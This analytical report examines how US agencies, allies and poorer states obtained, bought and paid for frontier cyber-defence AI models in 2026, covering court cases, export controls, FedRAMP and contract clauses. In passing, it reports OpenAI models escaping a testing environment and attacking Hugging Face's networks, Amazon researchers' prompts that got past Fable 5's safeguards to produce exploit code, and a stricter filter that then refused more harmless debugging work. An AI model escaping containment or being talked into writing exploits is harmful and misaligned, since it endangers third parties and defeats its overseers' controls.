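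Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the 2018 law applied only to deceptive and intentionally subversive acts, and that openly refusing to drop a contract term was neither. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Her warning matters for cyber defence because OpenAI and Google also attach conditions to their most capable security models. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could in principle treat a disputed condition as a supply-chain risk.

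The two designations rested on different statutes, so striking down one did not require striking down the other, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. That difference does not explain why the courts disagreed about motive. Michael's memo supports both accounts, since it cites Anthropic's contract demands as well as its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also relied on Hegseth's public attack on the company's "arrogance", and on his announcing the designation before officials had written the analysis meant to justify it. I find her account more convincing because of that timing, though it does not settle whether the 2018 law allowed the exclusion anyway.

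### How parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5

The NSA, which had been ahead of CISA in getting access, lost some of that access in June. One of Defense One's two anonymous sources said some NSA analysts learned on 19 June that they could no longer use Mythos. The other said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements.

The headline of the original Nextgov story, DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026), links the loss to the Pentagon's designation, but the text that Defense One carried gives a different cause. Earlier in June, the administration had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, including American intelligence analysts.

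The official who corrected Warner's remark also said that the NSA's red teams had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that earlier versions remained available, unless other parts of the agency had separate arrangements. The loss shows how little control a government agency may have over such a tool.

On 1 July, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Anthropic was expected to restore both models with the Commerce Department's permission. By late August the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, according to its deputy director, quoted in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The NSA had taken a key role in a voluntary government programme for testing new models, though the official did not name the companies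 taking part. Testing could give the agency an early look at a model, but whether it could then use the model to defend its own networks would depend on the terms.

### How much each cause explains

The most direct explanation for CISA's lack of access in April is that Anthropic, which controlled the list of partners, had briefed the agency but not included it. But CISA may not have asked early or firmly enough, and the White House may have discouraged it. CISA got the model about a week after Anthropic announced that it was adding some 150 organisations to Glasswing. The programme's limited size may therefore have been part of the problem, but the timing alone does not prove it.

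The president's ban does not fully explain the delay. Lin suspended it 12 days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it was never legally in force while civilian agencies were waiting for the model. The other designation remained in force, but it applied to the Pentagon, whose NSA was among the first users. If the formal bans had decided who got Mythos, CISA should have had it before the NSA.

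The dispute probably delayed agencies indirectly. Federal officials had just removed Claude on the president's instructions. Lin's injunction allowed them to use it again but did not require them to, and a cautious technology chief would want White House approval first. The White House was mostly silent, according to people who spoke to Nextgov. They also said the cyber director's office had largely kept agencies from making their own decisions about AI models, which suggests there would have been some delay even without the dispute.

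A comparison with OpenAI could help separate the two causes, because OpenAI was offering its own cyber models to vetted users that spring and had no such dispute with the Pentagon. If civilian agencies got those models much sooner than Mythos, the political conflict was probably the main obstacle. If they waited just as long, missing guidance or ordinary bureaucracy would be a better explanation.

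### Where access stands at the end of 2026

Civilian agencies are in a stronger legal position than they were in March. In August, Lin ruled that eight of them, including the Treasury, the State Department and Homeland Security, had acted unlawfully when they cut off Anthropic on the president's orders, and she granted a permanent injunction. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported in late September that her ruling was still in effect, although Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) had predicted that the government would appeal. CISA may therefore use Anthropic's models, but the ruling does not require it to. Since October, government teams have also been able to apply to Anthropic's verification programme rather than wait for an invitation.

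The Pentagon's other designation remains. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. The NSA is part of the department that has excluded Claude, and it is unclear how any continuing use of Mythos at the NSA fits with that exclusion.

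There appears to be no public count of the federal agencies using Mythos in December 2026. It is also unclear whether the White House ever gave CISA the rules it lacked in June.

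## What happens to defenders abroad when the United States restricts a model?

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it supplies sensitive goods or technology to foreigners. The US government had long used them to keep products such as advanced chips from China. In June 2026 it used them for the first time to block access to an AI model, and for two weeks no customer of any nationality could use Anthropic's two newest models.

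### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June: Claude Fable 5 to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to the company. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. This applied regardless of location, so it covered a British citizen on a work visa in San Francisco and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order made no exception for allied governments.

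The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

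Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that bypassed Fable's safeguards. Given these prompts, Fable identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit code. If that is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others can repeat the test.

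Access returned in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anyone | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | US organisations with government approval |
| 1 July | Customers worldwide | "Restored", but Anthropic did not specify for whom |

The letter of 26 June cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described these partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing access for its other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

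Lutnick attached three conditions, according to the German broadcaster DW. Anthropic must look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The filter stops more harmless coding and debugging requests, so Fable came back slightly less useful to defenders.

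Mayer Brown considers the legal basis novel. The Commerce Department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and since 2009 it had said in published opinions that using software remotely was not an export. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but it covered every foreigner in every country. By the same reasoning, the department could restrict any American cloud product that finds vulnerabilities, including products that hospitals and utilities abroad already use. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

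### What defenders in allied countries lost

Businesses and government users in allied countries lost both models without warning and usually had no contractual remedy, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, an August 2026 article by University of Surrey researchers Woodward and Rogoyski. Buying through a big cloud provider did not help, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic. Some companies had to stop mid-task.

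The damage to security was probably small this time. Fable had been on sale for three days, and its safeguards already blocked most cyber work. Losing Mythos 5 was more serious, but few organisations had it, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite no breach that followed. A suspension would do much more damage if it came after defenders had spent a year building their work around a model.

The timing was still awkward, because on 22 June, while both models were off, the Five Eyes intelligence agencies (of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged leaders to use AI deliberately to strengthen their defences. They warned that the timeline was "not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

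### How British and European bodies got Mythos

Most of the first users of Mythos were American, including several banks, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Britain was better placed than other allies because its AI Security Institute could test Mythos Preview in the spring. The institute also helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. But these tests mainly help a government judge how dangerous a model is, and a hospital in Leeds is no safer until somebody uses the model on the hospital's software.

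The European Union had a harder time getting access. In the spring, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and representatives of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The following week, OpenAI gave the European Commission access to its own new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A Commission spokesperson warned that once the EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers in August, the Commission would make sure it got Mythos if needed.

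Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing at the end of May, which would make it the first EU body with access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Press reports in June that ENISA already had the model were premature, because the two sides still had to agree on how to keep access secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, and on how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only about three months after the offer and did not get the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

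The export order accounts for at most 18 days of that delay. It may have made EU officials more cautious, but the rest of the delay seems to have come from ordinary bargaining over terms, which would have taken time without the order.

### Who heard first about the encryption weaknesses

Allies also depend on Washington to tell them what the models have found. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. It urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In a joint statement three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are keeping their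 methods secret.

Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on 3 December that Britain had heard about the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. He confirmed that it was new and valid but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, were "for NSA".

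US officials may have had a long head start. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report that the companies began private talks with the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the summer. It is unclear when Britain got its briefing, or whether governments without such close intelligence ties got one at all.

There are good reasons for secrecy here, because details could help attackers and no single supplier can patch a weakness in mathematics that much of the internet relies on. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic did publish attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened form of the AES cipher, but its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* explains that neither attack affected any system in use.

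Defenders abroad can act without the details, since the post-quantum standards are public, but they can't judge how quickly to move or which systems to move first. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, while Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. A government that has had no briefing has to guess which date is the better guide. The companies' earlier date might suggest that Britain's is too late, but the NCSC knew about the discovery and kept its timetable, and Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

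### Is access to frontier AI part of national defence?

Woodward and Rogoyski think it is becoming so. They argue that defenders will increasingly need tools comparable to those of attackers, because AI already does much of the work in some attacks. In a 2025 espionage campaign, for example, Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical steps. But the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, and the June order showed that a government can cut off access within hours. Attackers are harder to cut off, because they can download open-weight models or use commercial accounts under false pretences. A country without access could then face near-frontier attacks with inferior defences, much like one of Murphy and Stone's trailing-edge organisations.

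The argument is weaker on how much defenders need the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that sorting security logs, deciding which patches matter most and reviewing code often don't require it. They also raise the objection that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, and for that reason they call the danger prospective, not immediate. In November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* similarly blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that exploits longstanding weaknesses. A hospital with a known, unpatched flaw needs someone to install the patch, and losing Mythos makes little difference to that.

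The June order may have been a one-off, but Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse powers that have proved effective. Some later evidence supports them. OpenAI, reportedly at the government's request, first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Constantin also relays Axios's claim that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. These cases show growing government control over releases but, unlike the June order, they did not take away a model that customers abroad were already using.

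### Which remedies would have helped in June?

Woodward and Rogoyski want allied governments to negotiate standing guarantees, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. This is the cheapest of their proposals and the only one that would preserve access to the strongest models. But an exemption for allied citizens would have failed on 12 June, because Anthropic could not tell which users were allied citizens. The letter of 26 June exempted particular organisations and their foreign staff, which requires only a list of customers. An ally could ask the United States to add its cyber agency, its grid operators and its hospitals' software suppliers to such a list before the next order. It could also ask for early warning of discoveries like December's.

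A guarantee is only as reliable as the government that gives it. Despite its long alliance with the United States, Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States could deny it access to GPS in a crisis.

Running models on domestic computers gives a country a fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a national facility at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas a single training run for a large frontier model may cost more than a billion by 2027. Britain has committed £2 billion to expand its public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain can therefore run capable models for its public services but cannot train a rival to Mythos.

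For most countries, the model on those computers would be open-weight. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, still trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks in British and American government tests. Woodward and Rogoyski advise keeping a local copy of the weights, which is sensible because Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models in July. They also recommend rehearsing the switch to the fallback, so that losing a model weakens a defender's work without stopping it.

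Their advice to use two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, is harder to follow. The only producer countries are the United States and China, and a British water company's regulator may well object to a Chinese supplier. Two American suppliers would protect the company against an order like June's, which named one developer, but not against an order that covered both.

Pooling lets small countries share the cost. The EU is planning "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI processors each. But Europe imports the processors, which are also subject to American export controls. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Center for a New American Security index in which about 70% of national AI projects had a foreign partner, usually an American one.

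Any of these facilities would need people who can test and run the models, and Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of training and keeping such staff at tens of millions of dollars a year. They also argue that money spent on basic infrastructure security almost certainly buys more protection today than money spent on training models. That is surely right, but few small states were about to train a frontier model. The harder choice is between basic security and a national facility for running models, which they don't compare. If basic failings cause most intrusions, patching and monitoring should usually come first.

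### Countries short of access, money and computing power

Much less is known about poorer countries. Woodward and Rogoyski compare six national or regional AI programmes, including those of India and Kenya but none from the poorest states. India has government-supported models for its own languages and a supercomputer financed by the United Arab Emirates. Kenya is using its geothermal energy to attract data centres but still depends on foreign platforms and hardware. Neither example shows whether a ministry or hospital in those countries can use a frontier model for cyber defence.

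A cyberattack can become a national emergency for a small state. Costa Rica declared one in 2022 after criminals attacked its government with ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays.

When these countries solve one shortage, they often face another. An open-weight model needs no permission from Anthropic or Washington, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3. A government could rent them from a cloud company, but it would then have to pay regularly and, in most cases, rely on a foreign supplier that could cut it off. Free access to Mythos would avoid the cost of computing, but a ministry with old systems might not meet the security requirements for joining Glasswing. Skilled staff are scarce too, and many leave for countries with better AI infrastructure.

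A smaller open-weight model on modest hardware is probably the most realistic option for many of these governments. It could help a small team sort alerts and decide what to patch first, even if it missed flaws that Mythos would find.

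## How long does a public body take to buy and approve an AI model?

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026. US federal agencies that already used its ChatGPT Enterprise service could get the new model the next day because they already had a budget, a contract and an approved product. An agency with none of these could easily need more than a year to get it. The US government doesn't appear to publish a figure for the whole process, only for some of its stages.

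### From a need to a working tool

A federal agency that wants a model to look for flaws in its own software first needs money. Agencies send their requests to the White House budget office each September for a financial year that starts in October of the next year, so a new item takes at least a year to fund. If Congress passes only a stopgap budget, agencies generally can't start anything new. An agency can avoid the wait by paying from an existing technology budget.

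The agency then needs a supplier. Open competition guards against favouritism and high prices, but a losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which has up to 100 days to decide. The agency usually has to delay the work until then.

Ordering from an existing contract is quicker. The General Services Administration (GSA) launched the OneGov programme in April 2025 to negotiate such deals with technology companies. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) announced a deal that August offering each agency ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 for a year. GSA expected the replacement deal to run for 27 months from 1 October 2026. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* extended the same offer to state, local and tribal governments. A town must still follow its own purchasing rules but no longer has to negotiate a price.

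Contract terms set out who owns the data and what happens when the supplier changes the model. The security authorisation covers the service that hosts the model. Privacy staff check what personal data the tool will hold. If the agency will look up records by people's names, it must publish a notice and allow 30 days for comments. A tool that reads only source code may need little of this, while one that reads staff login records may need all of it. A senior official then accepts the remaining risk by granting an "authority to operate", and technical staff connect the tool and decide who may use it.

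| Step | What it protects against | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Budget request | Spending that nobody has approved | At least a year for a new item; no wait if money is available |
| Choice of supplier | Favouritism, high prices | Up to 100 days more if a loser protests; much less under an existing contract |
| Contract terms | Loss of control over data, dependence on one supplier | No fixed time |
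| Security authorisation | A badly protected hosting service | Months for a new service; no wait if FedRAMP already lists it |
| Privacy review | Misuse of personal data | No fixed time; 30 days for comments if a public notice is necessary |
| Authority to operate | Risks particular to the agency's own systems | Each agency sets its own pace |
| Installation | Wrong settings, access for the wrong people | Days to months, depending on the systems involved |

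Some of these steps can run side by side, so adding up the last column would exaggerate the total.

### How FedRAMP works

Before FedRAMP began in 2011, every agency had to assess a cloud service for itself, even if others had already done so. FedRAMP lets them share one assessment. It has three main levels (Low, Moderate and High), which reflect how much harm a breach would do.

On FedRAMP's traditional route, a company first finds an agency willing to sponsor it. It documents how it meets the required security controls (323 at the Moderate level) and pays an independent assessor to test them. FedRAMP staff then review the results. In July 2025 GSA reported that it had cut the wait for this review from more than a year to about five weeks, not including the company's own preparation time.

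FedRAMP announced a faster approval route, called 20x, in March 2025. OpenAI (2026) describes 20x as relying less on documents and more on "Key Security Indicators", which are measurable signs that a company runs its service safely. Software checks many of them and keeps checking after approval. A company also no longer needs an agency to sponsor it. In August 2025, FedRAMP moved AI chat services to the front of the queue.

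ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API, the connection through which other software uses its models, received a 20x authorisation at the Moderate level on 27 April 2026, almost nine months after the $1 contract. In that time OpenAI had gone from GPT-5, released the day after the deal, to GPT-5.5. It is unclear how much of the nine months was spent on assessment, because FedRAMP was still developing the route and OpenAI's announcement gives no application date. The delay still shows that a signed contract can be of limited use for most of a year unless an agency is prepared to assess the service itself.

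Even with the authorisation in place, each agency makes its own decision. It can reuse OpenAI's evidence, which saves a lot of work, but it must still check that its own settings and data are suitable.

A FedRAMP certification applies to a listed cloud service, not to a model or a company. A new model can therefore reach agencies quickly through a service that FedRAMP has already approved, while a new product from the same company may take longer. In April, for example, federal customers were still waiting for Codex Cloud, OpenAI's online coding agent. OpenAI adds such features by sending FedRAMP a "Significant Change Notification", and acknowledges that its federal service lags behind its commercial one. An agency that rents the same model from a different cloud provider needs to check that provider's authorisation instead.

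This version of ChatGPT is authorised at the Moderate level, which covers sensitive but unclassified information, so an agency can't use it to examine classified systems. A federal security team that wants GPT-5.6 Cyber also has to get into OpenAI's Daybreak programme and confirm that the authorised service includes that model.

### GPT-5.6, from preview to government desks

The US government saw GPT-5.6 before the public did. On 26 June OpenAI gave Sol, the strongest version, to about 20 partners the government had approved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). It released GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days later, after what Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, describes as the first clearance of an American frontier model through a government access process.

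Federal customers got OpenAI's advanced models one day after the public, an OpenAI spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW. The outlet's article, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, appeared in early August, which could wrongly suggest that agencies had waited nearly four weeks. The review before release delayed everyone for longer than FedRAMP delayed the agencies.

Some federal employees could not use GPT-5.6 on 10 July. According to an unnamed source, staff at the Department of Health and Human Services got it in late July, roughly two to three weeks after the public. OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.5, had been in the federal service since at least 27 April, at least 73 days before GPT-5.6. The health department's wait was at most about 30% of that time, so it was a nuisance but left the department with a current model for most of the period.

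The Pentagon waited much longer for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that the department's AI platform, which serves 3 million people, would offer a custom version. In mid-June, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) still described the launch as upcoming. The five months between the announcement and the planned launch are about twice the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so a model chosen at the start could be out of date by launch.

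The drawback of the one-day approval is that FedRAMP assesses how well a company protects its service but does not examine how each new model behaves. That summer, OpenAI models including GPT-5.6 Sol got out of a testing environment and attacked the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said at a conference on 23 July that firms that were careless about security had no place in the federal marketplace. Nextgov does not report any change to OpenAI's authorisation.

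### What the government wants in its contracts

Two memoranda from the White House budget office set the main federal rules on buying AI in 2025. M-25-22 came out in April and applied to new purchases from October. It directs agencies to avoid dependence on a single supplier, to prevent suppliers from training models on non-public government data without permission, and to prefer American AI. M-26-04 followed in December and carried out a presidential order requiring agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". Contractors were still citing M-25-22 as current policy in August 2026.

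GSA set out to turn much of this into standard contract language and published a first draft clause in March 2026. Companies objected to its breadth, its ban on foreign AI components and the unlimited licence it gave the government, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). The draft would also have stopped an AI system from refusing government requests because of its supplier's policies, a central issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. GSA dropped that rule in its second draft, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026).

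The second draft appeared on 17 June. GSA said it was consulting again before acting because the subject was complex (*General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). It had received more than 75 comments by August. Palantir, which sells data software to many agencies, wanted GSA to withdraw the clause, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The company thought it was irrational to hold a platform company responsible for another firm's model.

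*Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, raised the most detailed objections. The coalition's members sell to the government, and most build on other companies' models, so they can't see a model's training data or force its developer to change its terms. The coalition also complained that contractors would have to report security incidents within 72 hours, on top of the reporting that FedRAMP, CISA and the Pentagon already require. PSC, another contractors' association, welcomed several of the June changes and asked for a phased start and less paperwork (PSC 2026).

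GSA announced the final version of its AI contract clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", a policy that applies before the formal rulemaking is complete. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* show that most of the changes from the draft favoured contractors.

| Subject | June draft | Contractors' objection | Final clause |
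|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract in which a language model processes government data, with some exceptions | Could reach a contractor's own drafting and research tools | Only when the government is buying AI |
| Accuracy | The model "must be truthful" | No current model can guarantee this | The supplier must make "reasonable efforts" |
| Breaches of the clause | Report any known breach within 72 hours | Includes trivial paperwork errors | Report material breaches within 72 hours |
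| Cost of removing a model after termination for bias | Supplier pays reasonable costs | Supplier may be paying for another firm's model | No more than 25% of the affected order |

GSA said it wanted to cut duplicated compliance work and make the clause commercially workable while still protecting government data. One critic, the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, called the result a significant improvement. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that she didn't know exactly what this meant. Officials have not defined the test, so suppliers can't easily prepare for it.

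Open-weight models are a harder case. Nvidia had warned that the June draft would shut them out, because their developers never see government data and have no contract under which to accept duties. The final clause relaxes its foreign-control requirements for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the code and training data along with the weights. Most well-known open models don't qualify because their developers publish only the weights. But the clause now passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, so a developer who merely posts a model online may escape most of those duties. Contracting officers will have to work out how the two provisions fit together, and a cautious one may avoid open-weight models.

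The rule on updates may be the most useful part for a security team. It gives a supplier seven days to report a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards or makes its output worse. It is less clear whether the supplier must report a stricter filter, such as the one that made Anthropic's Fable 5 refuse more debugging work in July. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private companies copy another part of the clause, which lets the buyer access and test a replacement model. A small firm would benefit from this term but is unlikely to have GSA's power to insist on it.

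GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of government-wide contracts on 6 November. When it issued the policy, GSA had not set a date for the formal rulemaking, which would include another round of public comments. The rulemaking was still to come in late November.

### How Britain does it

Britain has no direct equivalent of FedRAMP. Public bodies buy many cloud services from an online catalogue called G-Cloud, usually without running a new competition. Suppliers describe how they meet the National Cyber Security Centre's cloud security principles, and each buyer decides whether the answers are good enough. If a body runs its own open competition, the Procurement Act 2023 normally requires it to allow at least 25 days for electronic bids and to wait eight working days before signing the contract.

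In principle this is quicker than the American system, because a supplier doesn't have to wait for central authorisation. But buyers must judge security themselves. A large department can employ people to do this, while a district council may have to rely on the supplier's claims.

British auditors have found that much of the delay comes from outside procurement. The National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023 for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). Only 37% had put any AI into use, though 70% were testing or planning it. A year later Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, in *Use of AI in Government* (2025), blamed poor data and old technology, among other things. An estimated 28% of central government's systems were outdated in 2024, and 21 of the 72 highest-risk ones had no funding for repairs. A department can buy an AI model in a month and still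 be unable to connect it to an outdated system. Neither report timed a purchase from start to finish, so they don't show whether Britain is faster overall.

The European Union may move in the opposite direction. The European Commission has proposed "sovereignty" requirements for cloud companies that sell to public bodies, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington. The requirements could reduce the risk of another sudden cut-off like the one in June, but buyers would have one more thing to check.

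### Are the checks worth the wait?

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory argue that the American defence establishment can barely use the strongest models for its most important work. They mainly blame a shortage of computing infrastructure and slow policy and procurement, but they don't measure how much each contributes. A faster purchase would not help a laboratory that has nowhere to run the model. The paper predates OpenAI's authorisation by five months, but the Pentagon's wait for ChatGPT suggests that policy and procurement were indeed slow.

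Skipping the checks could be worse than waiting for them. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds Orion, a network management product that many agencies trusted. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, and the attackers went on to break into at least nine federal agencies. An AI tool that scans for flaws would be an even better target, because it holds the agency's source code and a list of unfixed weaknesses, which would save an attacker the work of finding them.

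Approval doesn't prevent every compromise. In the SolarWinds attack, the dangerous version arrived as a routine update to a product already in use. Microsoft's cloud email had a FedRAMP authorisation when attackers read officials' messages in the 2023 breach. An assessment makes some failures less likely, but the agency still needs to limit what the tool can reach and monitor what it does.

Whether approval should be faster depends on which step is slow. Checking how a supplier protects its customers' data has an obvious security purpose. Waiting a year for a budget cycle has a financial purpose but doesn't make the tool safer, and a second agency that repeats the first one's assessment learns little. FedRAMP's approach of approving a service once and letting new models into it removes much of that waste. It would be safer if each agency also briefly tested the new model on its own systems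 before giving it access to anything important. A few days of testing would add little delay when models are released more than two months apart.

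## What does AI defence cost, and who can pay?

An organisation that has permission to use a model still has to pay for it. The model is often a small part of the bill, because the organisation must also pay staff to check the model's findings, fix the software and keep services running in the meantime.

### What an organisation pays for

*Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) measured the cost of searching for software flaws with AI agents, which are programs in which a model reads files and runs commands by itself. Four agents were given ten tasks from a benchmark of real flaws in open-source software. For each task, an agent got the code and a starting point and had two hours to find an input that crashed the program. A set of ten tasks cost between $8.58 and $58.22.

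Spending more did not reliably help. Three of the agents ran the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One succeeded on all ten tasks for $8.58, while another succeeded on five for $49.34. An add-on meant to save money almost tripled the third agent's bill, and its successes fell from five to two. Lu and Chen ran each combination only once, so luck may explain some of these differences, but the software around a model affects the price.

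Other researchers report similarly low costs. *Antaeus* (2026) scanned 35 software projects for a few hundred dollars, or about $27 for each flaw it detected. RepoAudit, a tool described in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), averaged $2.54 per project. These figures cover only the use of the model, the first of six costs.

| Cost | What the organisation pays for | Would a cheaper model reduce it? |
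|---|---|---|
| Model usage | Tokens, including those spent on failed searches | Yes |
| Connecting software | Setting up the agent and giving it safe access to code and logs | Hardly |
| Checking results | People who confirm that each flaw is real and serious | Only if it also raised fewer false alarms |
| Repairs | Writing a patch, or replacing equipment its maker no longer supports | No, though a better model can draft patches |
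| Testing | Trying the patch on a copy of the system | Slightly, if AI writes some of the tests |
| Downtime | Lost service or manual work while staff install the patch | No |

The mix of costs depends on the defender. A software company pays mainly for checking and fixing its own code. A water utility would spend little on tokens, but it may have to pay for a supplier's visit and run its pumps by hand during an update.

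### Illustration: what $100,000 in credits would cover

This is an illustrative estimate of how much scanning Anthropic's credits for states and other agencies would buy, based on December 2026 prices, research data and some assumptions.

Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An agent rereads the same material many times, and the service can store that material temporarily in a cache. Reading from the cache costs $0.20 per million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The cost-management company CloudZero confirms that Mythos 5.2 has the same price list.

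**Amount of code.** *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes a scanner that first discards every function (a small unit of code) that outside input can't reach. This step needs no AI model. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it cut 15,232 functions to 390. The illustration assumes an agency searches each of the 390 once.

Lu and Chen's agents used an average of just under 4 million tokens per task, with averages for different set-ups ranging from about 1 million to 14.5 million. If 80% of the tokens come from the cache at $0.20 per million, 15% are new input at $8 per million and 5% are output at $40 per million, a million tokens costs $3.36 overall.

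| Tokens per search | Cost per search | Cost per codebase like OpenSSL | Codebases covered by $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $3.36 | $1,310 | 76 |
| 4 million | $13.44 | $5,242 | 19 |
| 14.5 million | $48.72 | $19,001 | 5 |

In the middle case, the credit pays for one pass over 19 large codebases, or six if nothing comes from the cache. One pass will miss some flaws, and making three passes with caching would also reduce the number to six. Even six large codebases is a lot of scanning for most state agencies.

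The agency must then check the flaws the model reports. Suppose the model reports 13 flaws in each of the 19 codebases, or about 250 in total. If a specialist who costs $100 an hour needs four hours to check each one, checking them all would cost about another $100,000. The agency would still have to pay for repairs, testing and downtime.

### What state governments can afford

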